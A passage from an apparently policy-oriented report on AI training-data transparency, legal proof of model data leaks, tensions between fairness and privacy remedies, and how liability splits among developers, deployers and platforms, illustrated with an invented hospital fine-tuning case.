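The fall in the average overstates the change in companies' behaviour, because the researchers kept only 9 questions unchanged, made others stricter and added companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. But only 7 of the 23 companies they approached agreed to submit a report, compared with 14 of 19 in 2024, and some companies stopped publishing facts they had previously disclosed.

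The number of EU training summaries has grown more than their detail. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for summaries in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page reports that by early December their group had found 80 summaries and listed 46 models whose summaries it could not find. The same page cites a Euractiv report that the AI Office is investigating compliance.

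The group grades each summary from A+ to F. The summaries it had graded from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all got C or C+ for transparency, and C or D+ for usefulness to people who want to enforce their rights. Apertus, an open model from a Swiss public initiative, got A and A+, so detailed disclosure is possible, at least for a developer with no commercial secrets to protect. A low grade does not prove a breach, because the group also marks companies down for leaving optional fields blank.

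OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is a typical example. It gives the amount of text as "more than 10 trillion tokens" and names one public dataset, Common Crawl. In the part of the form for the most relevant websites, OpenAI lists types of site, such as legal resources and "community and general-interest sites". OpenAI states that filters reduce personal information but does not state how much remains. In August, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no provider had named the websites it crawled.

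The Californian disclosures are similar. Goodwin (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic appeared to meet the law's requirements without revealing details of individual datasets. A patient who suspects that a leaked medical forum is in a model's training data can't confirm it from a list of website types, and a hospital can't use such a list to choose between models. Companies do have a fair reason to keep some details secret, since a full list of sources would help competitors.

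### Proving what happened

The patient whose name leaked has an unusually strong case because the letter came from the hospital. Someone who finds a fake nude of themselves online usually does not know which model made it. If a public chatbot reveals someone's diagnosis, the source could be a web page, a hacked database or a correct guess.

Random sampling makes it harder to prove a fault. Suppose the hospital's model reveals a particular name in 1 draft out of 500. An expert who repeats the original prompt 100 times has an 82 per cent chance (0.998^100) of never seeing it. Failing to reproduce a leak is therefore weak evidence that none occurred, unless the expert can repeat the test thousands of times. A log of the prompt, output, model version and sampling settings would be much better evidence. The AI Act will require automatic logs from high-risk systems, but an ordinary drafting tool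 does not count as high-risk.

Because the original model's weights are open, an expert can compare the probability that the original and fine-tuned models give to a patient's name in the same sentence. If the probability is 1 in 10 million in the original and 1 in 50 in the fine-tuned model, and the names of another hospital's patients show no similar rise, fine-tuning on the first hospital's letters is almost certainly the cause. But the expert also needs the fine-tuned weights, which only the hospital and the contractor have, so a court may have to order them to provide access.

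European law eases the burden of proof for some claims. If a patient shows facts that suggest a hospital discriminated against them because of their ethnicity, the hospital must prove that it did not. A new Product Liability Directive, which covers software put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. Courts can also presume a defect where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination or a privacy breach by itself. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability that would have helped with a wider range of claims.

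### Remedies that get in each other's way

To find out whether its letters treat ethnic groups differently, the hospital needs to know patients' ethnicity, which is sensitive data. It could guess from names, but wrong guesses blur the result. Suppose 80 per cent of the patients whom software labels as minority really are, and 90 per cent of those it labels as majority really are. If the errors are unrelated to what the letters contain,

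measured gap = (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) × true gap

and a real gap of 10 percentage points looks like 7. When the errors are related to the outcome, guesses can exaggerate a gap instead, as Jiahao Chen and colleagues showed with mortgage data in 2019. Letters to invented patients would avoid using sensitive data, but they have the same blind spots as any matched test.

Differential privacy could have prevented the leak, but it tends to reduce accuracy more for small groups. The DP-SGD formula given earlier shows why. If n letters in a batch all push the model in the same direction, their combined push is at most n/σ times as strong as the noise. With σ at 5, the ratio is up to 198 for 990 letters in German but only 2 for 10 letters in Turkish. In 2019 Eugene Bagdasaryan, Omid Poursaeed and Vitaly Shmatikov found that private training reduced a face classifier's accuracy more for darker-skinned people,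 who made up a small share of the data.

Cleaning the data can also harm minorities. Jesse Dodge and colleagues reported in 2021 that filtering a large web collection with a list of banned words had removed 42 per cent of documents in African American English and about 6 per cent of those in White-aligned English. Courtney Mansfield and colleagues found in 2022 that software for removing names more often missed those associated with Black and Asian people. A hospital using such software would leave its minority patients more exposed in a data leak.

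Records that help establish the truth can also reveal private information. In 2012 *Vice* magazine published a photograph of the fugitive businessman John McAfee with its metadata intact, and the coordinates showed that he was in Guatemala. A provenance record that included a location could expose a journalist's source in the same way. The hospital's logs carry a similar risk, because proof that a letter leaked a diagnosis contains that diagnosis.

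The remedies can still be used despite these conflicts, but a regulator should check how each one affects the others before requiring it. The hospital could hold ethnicity data separately, give auditors access for a fixed period, and delete its logs once patients have had time to complain.

### Developers, deployers or platforms?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For faults that every user inherits, that is usually the developer. If 2,000 hospitals use one model and each runs a basic bias test costing €20,000, together they would spend €40 million on a test that the developer could run once. Only the developer can remove duplicates from the original training data. The developer can also build in marks that identify synthetic content, although people who download the weights can switch these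 off.

The argument for holding developers responsible is weaker for uses they cannot foresee. A developer held responsible for every fine-tuned copy of its model would have good reason to stop publishing weights. The deployer chooses the task, supplies the new data and sees the results. In the invented case, the hospital could have prevented all three harms, and removing the names would have taken little effort compared with the damage.

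But a small clinic may not know that fine-tuning can store names in a model, and open-weight licences usually disclaim all liability. If the law puts every duty on deployers, developers have less reason to warn them. A better division would make developers responsible for testing the model as released and disclosing known faults, and deployers for what they add and how they use it. A patient should be able to claim full compensation from the hospital, which could then recover a share from the contractor or the developer. The GDPR already lets a controller that has paid in full recover a processor's share, but the developer is usually neither a controller nor a processor of the hospital's letters.

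Platforms played no part in the hospital's mistakes, and giving them broad duties to judge content would lead them to remove genuine material, because detectors make many errors. The case for regulating platforms is that other rules cannot reach some people. When an anonymous user makes a fake nude with a downloaded model, the victim cannot find the user and the developer cannot recall the model. The platform showing the picture may be the only party that can limit the harm.
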